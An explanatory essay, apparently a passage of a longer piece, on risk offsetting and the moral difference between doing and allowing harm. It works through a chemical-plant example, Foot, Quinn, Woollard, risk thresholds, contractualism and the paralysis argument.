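# Risk offsetting and the difference between doing and allowing harm

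## What is risk offsetting, and how does doing harm differ from allowing it?

Risk offsetting means pairing an action that raises a risk of harm with another that lowers a risk of harm, and citing the pair as the justification. Carbon offsets are a familiar example. A traveller takes a flight, then pays for a project meant to keep as much greenhouse gas out of the air as the flight put in. Anyone who runs a dangerous activity and can point to harm prevented elsewhere could argue the same way. The philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether imposing a risk that would be excessive on its own can be permissible if the same person also removes an equal amount of risk. They answer that it is permissible in some cases but not in others.

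Much of the difficulty comes from the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm to happen. This view seems to be part of ordinary morality. If it is right, an operator cannot simply subtract the deaths it prevents from the deaths it causes.

### One plant, four offsets

A chemical plant stands beside a town of 100,000 people. Its emissions add 1 in 100,000 to each resident's chance of dying in a given year, which comes to one expected death a year (100,000 × 1/100,000). "Expected" means on average. If the residents' risks are independent, roughly 37 years in every hundred pass without a death, and in some years two or three people die. The operator leaves the emissions as they are and pays for a measure that prevents two expected deaths a year. Its net risk, the risks it adds less the risks it removes or prevents, is then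 minus one expected death a year.

Four quite different measures fit that description.

| Variant | What the operator pays for | Each neighbour's yearly risk, emissions and measure together | Source of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own plant | A new storage tank, in place of one whose possible rupture put each neighbour at a risk of 2 in 100,000 | Down 1 in 100,000 | The operator |
| Same neighbours | A flood wall that cuts each neighbour's risk of drowning by 2 in 100,000 | Down 1 in 100,000 | The river |
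| Strangers | Crash barriers on a distant highway, where two fewer people die each year | Up 1 in 100,000 | Traffic |
| Rival | A deal under which a competitor gives up a dirtier plant that would have put each neighbour at a risk of 2 in 100,000 | Down 1 in 100,000 | The competitor |

The neighbours' figures depend on a baseline, the situation an action is compared with to decide whether it raises or lowers a risk. The table's baseline is a world in which the operator neither emits nor pays for the measure. A resident might well choose a town with no chemical plant at all, neither the operator's nor the competitor's. Compared with that, she is worse off even after the operator replaces the tank, and also under the rival deal. On both baselines, the flood wall leaves her better off and the highway barriers leave her worse off.

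### Compensation, benefits and "someone else would do it"

Compensation goes to someone who has already been harmed, whereas defenders of offsetting say that a successful offset leaves no one harmed. The philosopher John Broome argues for carbon offsets on this ground. An emitter who takes one unit out of the air for each unit put in adds nothing on balance, so does no harm and commits no injustice. Some climate activists mock offsetting by comparing it to stealing and then preventing a theft somewhere else. Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, thinks this comparison misses Broome's point, because the theft still leaves someone without their property, whereas a carbon offset that really worked would leave nobody worse off. The highway barriers differ from such an offset because they leave a victim uncompensated. When the emissions kill a neighbour, her family has a claim against the operator, and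 preventing crashes in another region does nothing to meet it.

The plant also makes fertiliser and pays wages. An operator that cites these is appealing to the benefits of the dangerous activity itself, as an ambulance driver who runs a red light can appeal to the patient's need for treatment. An offset is separate from the activity. The operator could build the flood wall and also stop the emissions, so it has to explain why it wants to keep emitting. Baras makes this point about theft, where part of what is wrong with robbing one person and protecting another is that the robber could have protected the second without robbing the first. If the operator answers that only the plant's profits can pay for the wall, it is again appealing to the activity's benefits.

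Another defence is that somebody else would run the plant anyway. This changes the baseline so that the harm counts as already there, and involves no second action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Frances Howard-Snyder's case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. Had Franz stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the victim, and Hans's readiness to do it doesn't make what Franz did any less wrong. Baras similarly thinks it would be wrong to buy a private jet even if another buyer would otherwise burn nearly as much fuel in it, though he would judge differently if his purchase cut emissions significantly. The rival variant of the plant example is different because the operator actually stops a competitor from building.

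### The doctrine of doing and allowing

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her cases, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track where five men are working and a track where one is, and he should plainly steer towards the one. In another, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit, and he could save them by framing an innocent man. Most of us find that appalling, though it also trades one life for five. Foot also argued that doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of it and let a sixth patient, who needs all of it, die, but they may not kill a man and use his body to make a serum that would save several others.

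The Catholic doctrine of double effect explains these judgements by intention, because the judge aims at a death while the driver only foresees one. Foot thought this explanation was wrong, and her counterexample resembles the plant. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. The hospital may not make the gas, even though his death would only be a side effect.

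Foot distinguished the cases by the kinds of duty involved. Negative duties require us to refrain from injuring people, positive duties require us to aid them, and negative duties are generally stricter. The tram driver must injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would be injuring one man to aid others. Even a very strict duty to aid does not carry the same weight as a negative duty, so a parent may not commit murder to get food for their starving children. But Foot did not claim that injuring one person could never be justified, however many lives it saved.

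Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander would be killing one person when she could have let five die, yet most people still think she may turn the tram. (Thomson later concluded that the bystander may not.) Frances Kamm's answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to put five people on each track. Nobody thinks the bystander may then turn the tram from one group to the other, so the difference between killing and letting die must matter even when larger numbers outweigh it.

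In papers of 1984 and 1985, Foot moved from duties to causes. Fiona Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2024) sets out this change in detail. We think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events. Someone who starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. Someone who could step in and doesn't, or who removes an obstacle that was holding the sequence back, merely allows it. This distinction differs from the one between moving and keeping still, since an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up.

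Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticised Foot and defended a version of the doctrine based on rights. In Woollard's retelling of his objection, a helpful man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace one day rushes off to save some friends instead. He allows the neighbour to die, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. Woollard repairs Foot's account by asking whether the sequence leading to harm is appropriately independent of the agent, rather than whether it was already under way, though she concedes that Foot never explained what this independence consists of.

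On Quinn's own test, a person does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. The action can also be that of an object that serves his purposes. For example, a passenger could stop a train before it crushes someone on the rails, but lets it run because he wants to reach drowning people further on. Quinn holds that the passenger kills the person on the rails, because the train's movement serves his purpose. An operator who merely lets a plant run to get its output is in much the same position.

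Quinn argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters because a person's body is his own. If others could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his own say would never decide what happened to his body, and it would seem "to belong to the human community". Howard-Snyder points out that a rule protecting only the upper half of his body would also give him some say, so Quinn's argument doesn't explain why he should be protected specifically against harm that others do rather than harm they allow.

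Woollard tries to supply the missing step in *If This Is My Body* (2013) and a 2015 book. In her cases, Bob will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital, and Victor is stuck on a hillside. Bob may drive on rather than use his car to block a boulder rolling towards Victor, but he may not push a boulder off his own route so that it rolls onto Victor. Pushing is part of the sequence that leads to Victor's death, while the absence of Bob's car is only a background condition. Pushing the boulder imposes on Victor by intruding on what belongs to him, and requiring Bob to give up his car and his life would likewise impose on Bob. Woollard argues that for anything to belong to a person, there must be both a constraint against others harming him and permission for him to withhold his own resources. One review of the book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), objects that her account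 seems to leave out some clear cases of doing harm.

### The case against the doctrine

James Rachels thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter morally. In one of his examples, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In another, Jones comes to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he applied this conclusion to famine relief, arguing that letting people die by not giving is just as bad as killing them.

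Quinn replied that the doctrine is about what it takes to justify an act, and neither Smith nor Jones has any justification. He drew a comparison with privacy rights. The police can override a householder's right to keep them out more easily than ordinary citizens can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by an ordinary citizen. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, also rejected Rachels's inference, because a factor can matter in one pair of cases and not in another. Scott Hill added a third man, who finds the boy drowning and kills him when he could have let him die. To Hill this looks worse than what either Smith or Jones did.

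Kagan and Jonathan Bennett raised a different worry, that nobody can draw the line in a place that both fits our judgements and matters morally. Kagan considered a test on which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. This test gives the wrong result when a king refuses food to his spendthrift younger brother. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne, so the test counts a refusal of aid as doing harm. A narrower test, on which an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent reacted differently, counts every failure to rescue as doing harm.

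Bennett proposed a cleaner test, under which an agent does harm if most of the ways he could have moved would not have led to it, and allows it otherwise. The number of ways a person could have moved hardly seems like something that could make killing worse than letting someone die, and Bennett agreed that it doesn't. He thought we condemn killing more because it is usually easier to avoid.

Bennett's test also has some strange implications. Suppose any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and set off a bomb that kills Bill. On Bennett's test, Henry merely allows the death if he waves his arm. Similarly, an assassin merely allows his victim to die if a second assassin stands ready to fire in his place. Woollard traces the problem in the assassin case to an assumption behind all such tests, that a person who does harm must have made the difference to whether it happened. These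 cases count against Bennett's way of drawing the distinction, but not against his demand that it be morally relevant. Quinn and Woollard try to meet that demand with their arguments about what belongs to a person.

Experiments raise a further doubt. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Some philosophers infer that our sense of doing and allowing depends on the baseline the wording suggests. Kamm responds with a case in which a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches town. The driver can arrive in time only by running over one healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so none would merely miss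 out on a gain, yet it still seems wrong to drive on.

### Removing a barrier

Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* concentrates on harms that occur because someone removes a protection. In his best-known pair of cases, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter instead moves the net to another building, where it will catch more people, McMahan judges that the firefighter lets the first jumper die.

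Under McMahan's rule, someone who removes a barrier to harm allows the harm, rather than doing it, only if he provided the barrier and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet begun to work. Woollard objects with the example of a bank account whose interest has fed a distant village for over a year. The aid is already working and needs no further effort from the account's owner, so the rule counts withdrawing the money as doing harm. Woollard thinks the owner merely stops helping, because the money is his.

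Others give one answer for all such removals. Quinn and Bennett class them as doing harm. Samuel Rickless, following the usual reading of Foot, classes them as allowing it, and suspects that the enemy's malice distorts our view of the net. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a separate category. They hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. The dispute also affects how we classify shootings because, as Jonathan Schaffer pointed out, pulling the trigger of many guns works by removing a barrier.

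The question of removing barriers also matters for offsets, because many offsets are themselves barriers. If the operator later tears down its flood wall to reuse the steel, it does harm under McMahan's rule, because the wall stands without further help and already protects the town. If the operator had instead paid each year to run pumps, switching them off would only be allowing harm. Under Woollard's rule, the answer depends on whether the wall belongs to the operator or to the town. An operator could then be free to let an offset lapse for reasons that would never excuse the emissions it was meant to balance.

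### Harm done against harm prevented

The figure of minus one death a year counts a death the plant causes and a death the operator prevents as the same unit with opposite signs. On Foot's account, they fall under different duties. The operator in the strangers variant resembles the hospital with the gas. It injures some people and aids others, and aiding more people than it injures does not by itself make its conduct permissible. The fact that the operator actively did the rescuing does not help justify the harm either. According to Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm.

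Replacing the storage tank is harder to classify, because the operator created the danger it removes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who poisoned a teapot this morning and can now either warn the one person who will drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. She seems obliged to warn the one. But she may not drive over an unconscious man to deliver the warning, even if that is the only way to reach five people who are about to drink. Stopping a harm that one has set in motion therefore appears to matter more than ordinary aid but less than not killing.

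How much damage this does to offsetting depends on what "harder to justify" means. It might mean only that a death caused weighs more than a death prevented, say ten times as much. Deaths caused and prevented could then still be weighed against each other, but the operator would have to prevent more than ten for each one it caused. Quinn's argument about the body rules out a rate of one to one but doesn't settle how high the rate should be. McMahan found it hard to believe that how a person acts on a single occasion could matter more than the entire extra life lost when he lets two people die rather than kill one. That is a reason to keep the rate low, or to give up the doctrine. Alternatively, "harder to justify" might mean that preventing harm cannot offset causing it at any rate, at least for harms of ordinary size. On this reading, the neighbour has a claim not to be harmed, the driver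 on the distant highway has a claim to be helped, and meeting the driver's claim does not satisfy the neighbour's.

Broome's defence is that an emitter whose offset succeeds has done no harm, so there is nothing to outweigh. Whether that is right depends on whether a mere risk counts as harm, and on whether the offset removes what the emitter added or only prevents something another person would have done. The defence fails on both points in the case of the highway barriers, because the emissions keep raising every neighbour's risk however few people die on the road.

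## When does creating a risk count as doing harm?

The tram driver and the judge in Foot's examples know who would die, but the operator of the chemical plant knows only that it has added 1 in 100,000 to each neighbour's yearly chance of dying. The doctrine of doing and allowing, in its usual form, does not cover acts that may turn out to harm nobody, and most real decisions are of that kind. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) treats certainty as one end of a scale. Pushing a boulder that is bound to crush someone is the extreme case of pushing a boulder that might roll down either of two slopes, one with a person on it and one empty.

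The two simplest ways of extending the doctrine to risk both fail. If it forbids every act that might harm someone, nobody may drive to work, since any trip might kill a pedestrian. If it forbids only acts that are certain to cause harm, it permits firing a revolver at a stranger when there is a one-in-six chance that the chamber is loaded. Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) when he asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. Tort law has a similar difficulty. According to *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, the possibility of harm to others cannot separate good risks from bad ones, and people who think it can are judging the same conduct once before the outcome and once after it.

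In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. The right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that also benefits the exposed person. Driving can pass this test because most people endangered by cars also depend on them, but playing Russian roulette with a stranger can't. On Hansson's view, an operator's offset would count only if it made the whole arrangement fair and advantageous to the neighbours, which crash barriers on a distant highway would not do.

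### A limit on probability

A more common proposal is a risk threshold. For example, an act might break the constraint against doing harm only if its chance of harming someone is above 5%. The risk from driving to work is far below that limit, and the risk from Russian roulette, at almost 17%, is well above it.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a flaw in such limits. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person has to decide how sure we must be that the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose we may shoot if the chance that he is innocent is no more than 5%. Suppose also that there are two such skiers, each with an independent 3% chance of being innocent. We may shoot either one, but the chance that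 both are guilty is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.09%, so shooting both carries a 5.91% chance of killing at least one innocent person. Shooting both therefore exceeds the limit, even though each shooting on its own is within it.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a claim that we not kill him if he is innocent, and each has a 3% chance of being innocent. The two skiers together do not make up a further person with a separate claim, so nobody can complain on his own behalf about the 5.91% chance that at least one of them is innocent.

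For a developer that splits one risky programme into many releases, how far the reply helps depends on who is exposed. If each release puts a different town at a 3% risk, no resident bears more than 3%, and on this view the developer may go ahead with all of them. If all the releases reach the same people, each person faces a 5.91% risk after two releases and about 46% after twenty. A constraint that protects individuals has to apply to the total risk that one agent puts on each individual, so splitting the programme does not help the developer in this case. The risk of a disaster that would strike everyone at once always accumulates in this way, because every release exposes the same people.

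Even where the reply works, it has a drawback. Each neighbour's risk from the chemical plant is far below any plausible limit, but there is a 63% chance in any year that the emissions kill somebody. If only each individual's risk counts, the threshold view gives no grounds for objecting to the plant.

Splitting can also happen inside a single decision. A tank that could fail in ten ways, each with a 1% probability, has roughly a 10% chance of failing. Someone who ignores every possibility below 5% will ignore all ten. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues generally against ignoring remote possibilities, partly because the result depends on how one divides them.

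A fixed limit on probability also doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that modestly benefits whoever presses it but has a chance, just below the limit, of killing one person. Before pressing it, you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Surely this is a reason to reconsider, but on the threshold view it isn't, because the probability is still below the limit. The view also can't account for changes in risk that don't cross the limit. In one of Unruh's cases, a pedestrian on a slippery road is already in danger when a driver speeds up towards her. If her risk was already above the limit, the threshold view can't explain what is wrong with speeding up.

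The same defect makes the 5% limit an odd test of offsets. An operator that cut the risk it poses to its neighbours from 6% to 4.9% would pass, while one that cut the risk from 20% to 6% would fail, even though it had done far more for its neighbours.

Shelly Kagan proposed a sliding threshold, on which the less likely an act is to do harm, the less good it must achieve to be permissible. Douglas Portmore objected that this still ignores the number of people at risk, so a probability low enough to permit endangering one person would also permit endangering a thousand. Unruh drops the threshold. She holds that the reason against an act with a given probability of doing harm is stronger than the reason against an act with the same probability of merely allowing it, and that other considerations can outweigh either reason. For example, it may be wrong to take a 1 in 1,000 risk of crushing someone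 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving someone else, but permissible to take that risk to save a life for certain.

This seems the better way to extend the doctrine, because it treats a small risk as a weak reason that becomes stronger as more people are exposed. But it is available only to those who, like Unruh, think that enough good can outweigh a constraint. Someone who thinks constraints are absolute can't count a weak reason of this sort as a constraint, and so still needs a threshold.

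### Risks that come to nothing

A man aims his revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. The stranger is unhurt and, if asleep, may never find out. Has the man done anything to him that needs to be justified?

John Oberdiek, in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), argues that imposing a risk on someone harms her even if no injury follows, because it reduces her autonomy. To run her own life, a person needs a range of acceptable options, and a risk can remove some of them. Someone who hides a trap on a footpath takes the path away as a safe route, even if a walker steps over the trap and never learns that it was there. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk removes safe options in the same way, and so sets back an interest of the person exposed.

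A sceptic can answer that the path was safe for this walker all along, given where she was going to step. To resist this, Oberdiek needs a notion of risk that depends on the available evidence rather than on how events turn out. The account also explains more about large risks than small ones. Living beside a trap-filled wood closes off many options, whereas an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 hardly stops the plant's neighbours from living as they please. That small risk gives the operator something to justify, though perhaps not very much. On this account, an offset would have to restore the safety the neighbours lost. Replacing the old storage tank comes close, since it makes living in the town safer than it was, but a rescue somewhere else does not restore any of the neighbours' safety.

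*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) also starts from rights, but it includes the rights of people who impose risks. An absolute right against every risk would leave nobody free to act, so Steigleder looks for principles that respect both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them.

Whether imposing a risk wrongs someone when it causes no harm may matter less than it seems. In *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*, Byrne doubts that there is much difference between the view that it does and the view that the risk-taker only risked wronging someone. Owing someone compensation is often a sign of having wronged them, but it can't settle the question here because there is no loss to compensate.

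Byrne is more interested in cases where the harm does happen and someone other than the killer made it more likely. A gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chambered revolver. Annie secretly swaps it for a six-chambered one, which raises Ben's chance of dying from one in two to two in three. The gunslinger fires and Ben dies. Annie did not kill him, and there was never any risk that she would. We also can't say that Ben would have lived if she had left the gun alone, because there is no fact about exactly how the gunslinger would have spun the original cylinder. Annie did change the spin, but so did a bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye, and he did not wrong Ben. Byrne concludes that Annie simply raised Ben's risk, and that this was enough to wrong him.

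Creating a risk can therefore be a wrong of its own even when it isn't killing. If Annie had only raised the risk of Ben's death, Byrne thinks she could offset the wrong by lowering that risk by the same amount. But if she had killed him, reducing his other risks would not change that. When fumes from the plant poison a neighbour, the operator seems to be in the same position as Annie if she had killed Ben.

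### Ex ante and ex post contractualism

Each neighbour of the plant faces only a tiny risk, but there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. Much recent work on which figure matters comes from contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other*. On this theory, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the person with the heaviest individual burden has the strongest objection. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, since his death is weighed against each person's discomfort separately and not against the total.

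Contractualists disagree about when to measure the burden. Ex ante contractualists measure it before the outcome, so they multiply the harm by its probability. Ex post contractualists count the harm at its full size, from the standpoint of whoever will end up suffering it, even if nobody can yet say who that will be. They count this person's objection before the outcome is known if we can expect that somebody will suffer the harm.

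*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) uses air travel to show how much the two views differ. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by a falling piece of aircraft. We should expect about ten injuries, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. Suppose also that giving up air travel is a burden of 1 to a would-be passenger, and losing an arm is a burden of 10,000.

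- Ex ante, each person on the ground has a burden of 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.01. That is less than the passenger's 1, so nobody on the ground can reasonably reject air travel.
- Ex post, someone on the ground will lose an arm. That burden is 10,000, so this person can reject air travel, whoever it turns out to be.

The ex post verdict is hard to accept because, as Elizabeth Ashford has argued, avoiding every remote risk of harm to people who don't stand to benefit would be extremely burdensome. Many contractualists have moved to the ex ante view for this reason, including Johann Frick in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his mass vaccination cases, Frick divides the risk to a whole population into separate gambles, one for each person, that each has reason to take. This doesn't work in the flight path case, because the people on the ground bear all of the risk without getting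 any of the benefit.

Endörfer limits the ex post view to foreseeable harms. In the simplest case, he counts a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people has a risk of roughly 1/*n*, which he treats as equivalent to a near-certainty that at least one of them will suffer it. The two conditions are not quite equivalent. The plant's neighbours meet the first exactly, but the chance of a death is only 63% in one year, rising above 99.99% over ten years. The splitting problem therefore returns, because an operator could make a foreseeable death unforeseeable by seeking permission one year at a time.

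The ex ante view has its own difficulty once someone has been harmed. One of the people on the ground, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses his left arm to falling debris. Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, would permit air travel if airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist isn't entitled to the second condition. If Jeb's objection to the risk was worth only a millionth of an arm, the airlines owe him only a millionth of the compensation for losing one. If the loss is valued at $1 million, they could settle what they owe by paying $1 to each of the ten million people. The total would be enough to compensate ten victims in full, but Jeb would receive only $1. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

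An ex ante contractualist might answer that most people would rather be insured against losing an arm than have a dollar, so they could reject any principle that offered them only the dollar. That would justify compensation as a kind of insurance, but it would not quite capture the thought that the airlines owe Jeb compensation because of what happened to him. The ex post view easily accounts for that thought, since compensation reduces the burden on which his objection is based. Endörfer adds that this makes the ex post view less prohibitive than its critics suppose, and he argues that it is less prohibitive even where compensation isn't feasible.

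The ex ante view's test is fairly easy for the plant's operator to meet. The flood wall lowers every neighbour's overall chance of dying, so none of them has a net burden to complain of. The highway barriers don't reduce the neighbours' burden, although a risk of 1 in 100,000 might be justifiable without any offset if the benefits to someone else were large enough. On the ex post view, the operator must justify the emissions to the neighbour they will kill. The wall doesn't help her unless she would otherwise have drowned, and no payment to her can make up for her death. The people the wall saves have an equally strong objection to a principle that forbids the wall, but not to one that requires the operator to build it and stop the emissions.

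### The paralysis argument

The harms discussed so far were foreseeable. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that the doctrine would forbid almost everything if it also covered the remote effects of ordinary acts.

MacAskill and Mogensen begin with a trip to the supermarket to buy milk. The trip slightly delays or speeds up many other people on the road. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can decide which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. So a different child may come into existence, and everything this child and its descendants do will follow in part from the trip. Some of them will cause accidents. The average American motorist has three or four in a lifetime, and about 3 in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. Over the generations, the trip leads to deaths that would not otherwise have happened. It also prevents deaths, and nobody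 has any reason to expect either number to be larger. MacAskill and Mogensen think each may run into the thousands or even the millions.

Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing harm cannot let a chance of saving a life cancel out a chance of killing someone, as a consequentialist can. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls the dice gets a dollar. Most people who believe in a constraint against doing harm would say that one ought not to roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing. Driving to the supermarket looks much the same, except that the driver gets milk instead of a dollar.

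The argument needs more than the claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it, since the trip also actively saves people. MacAskill and Mogensen, following Kagan, add that the reasons against harming are stronger than the reasons for benefiting. To argue that doing good yourself has no matching extra weight, they imagine that you have a vial of medicine, which you can use to save one person or hand to someone who can save five. In that case you should hand it over, so a rescue doesn't count for much more merely because it is your own.

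Suppose that a death one causes counts ten times as much as a death one allows, while a life saved counts once, whoever saves it. If going out for milk will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000, the trip scores −10,000 + 1,000, or −9,000. If one stays at home, just as many unforeseeable deaths and rescues can be expected, but one merely allows them, so the score is −1,000 + 1,000, or zero. The benefit of a carton of milk can't make up a difference of 9,000, and neither can saving a child's life, because the child will go on to affect even more people. It seems to follow that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen offer this conclusion as a reason to think that something in the usual constraints is wrong, not as a recommendation.

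If the argument were sound, ordinary offsetting would not work. Building a flood wall also disturbs traffic, so it would add unforeseeable harms to those of the plant, and the two lives a year it foreseeably saves would be far too few to outweigh these harms.

James Lenman suggested in a 2000 paper that effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee should normally not concern us. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "unforeseeable" can't just mean "below some fixed probability", citing the button that might kill a million people. This example shows that a single cut-off won't work, but it is less clear that Lenman needs one. In the button case you know what might happen and how likely it is, whereas in the milk case you know nothing that connects the trip to any particular death.

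Another reply is that most of the remote harms pass through other people's choices. Quinn wanted to exempt harms that are remote from what we do and more directly traceable to somebody else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a murderous dictator, knowing that a less scrupulous competitor will supply them if he doesn't. He should refuse, and the natural explanation is that selling would make him a party to the killings. But the trader knows what the weapons are for. A commenter on *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that we blame arms traders without blaming every supply chain that made some murder possible. In the commenter's view, the test is whether an act made a kind of event more likely, and going out for milk doesn't make fatal accidents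 in the 23rd century any more likely than staying in.

A long causal chain is not by itself an excuse. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage magician's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. If you press a button on the box knowing that a person in the front row will die as a result, you have killed that person, no matter how obscure the mechanisms are.

It is also doubtful that sitting still counts as merely allowing things to happen. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument lists this as a separate assumption, and there are counterexamples. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you can kill her by not moving. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they aren't fully confident that the argument favours immobility. If it doesn't, they expect it to demand something almost as unappealing, such as giving in to every impulse and never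 making a plan.

The forum essay instead disputes the arithmetic. The conclusion follows only if harms count for sufficiently more than benefits, and MacAskill and Mogensen never show that they do. In the example above, counting harms ten times as much was enough because the trip caused as many deaths as it prevented. If new lives contain far more good than bad, the benefits might outweigh the harms even at that weighting. The essay adds that having a child also has endless unforeseeable effects. Most people who believe in constraints don't think it wrong to have children, so they evidently don't hold the asymmetry in a form strong enough to produce paralysis.

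MacAskill and Mogensen themselves respond by accepting a very demanding morality. Someone who works to prevent human extinction aims to improve the long-run future, which could contain very many people, so the expected benefits might be large enough to justify acting. An offset could be justified in the same way if it improved the long-run future enough. The forum essay objects that this response fails by the argument's own reasoning, because an act that makes a long human future more likely also leads to vastly more people and vastly more harm, all of which would count as harm done.

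Unruh (2023) gives the reply most relevant to offsetting in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She explores the view that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the behaviour does not increase anyone's ex ante risk of harm. The trip for milk will lead to deaths, but its remote effects are as likely to benefit each person as to harm them. On this view, the constraint has no special force against the trip, so the paralysis disappears.

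MacAskill and Mogensen had rejected a similar reply because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose on-board computer will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian whenever stopping would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Most of us still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

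The trip for milk and the ambulance do differ, however, when we consider each harm separately. In her earlier thesis, Unruh suggests applying the constraint to each possible victim and each particular harm, rather than to a person's total risk. The ambulance raises every pedestrian's risk of being run over while lowering her risk of dying for want of treatment. The remote effects of the trip don't predictably raise anyone's risk of any particular harm. If she is right, lowering each neighbour's total risk is not enough to free the operator from the constraint. The flood wall protects the neighbours from drowning, but the emissions still raise their risk of being poisoned, and the offset would have to bring that risk back down.

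## Can a second action cancel the risk created by the first?

Barry and Cullity use boating examples to work out when removing as much risk as one adds makes conduct permissible. Motor boats from an upstream town discharge a toxin into a river that people downstream drink from. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* adds figures to the main example. One boat trip releases 100 units of the toxin, which adds one expected cancer death downstream. The boater, whom Barry and Cullity call Meg in a later paper, uses an extractor to remove 100 units from the river during her trip.

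Barry and Cullity judge Meg's pair of actions "risk imposition permissible", meaning that no risk it imposes makes it wrong. It could still be wrong for some other reason.

Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because it would also excuse Meg in two cases where they think she acts wrongly. In the first, the people downstream pay her to extract 100 units, and she then goes boating and puts 100 units back. In the second, her neighbour Ned is about to go boating, and she pays him to cancel and goes herself. In both cases, the river ends up exactly as toxic as if she had done nothing.

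### Why the extractor works

The extractor doesn't single out the molecules from Meg's boat, so her toxin may make someone ill while removing other toxin prevents someone else's illness. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, explain why she still imposes no risk. The risk an action imposes depends on its prospect, by which they mean the outcomes it might have, the harm in each and the probability of each. They imagine a lottery that picks one person to be harmed. Everyone's number is on a ball in a bag, and you shake the bag just before the draw. With a hundred people in the lottery, there is a 99% chance that your shake changes who loses. But everybody's chance of losing is still 1 in 100, so you have imposed no risk on anyone.

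In the same way, Meg changes who falls ill. Her neighbour Peg, who only rows, does too, because her oars stir the toxin already in the river. Neither makes anyone downstream more likely to be harmed.

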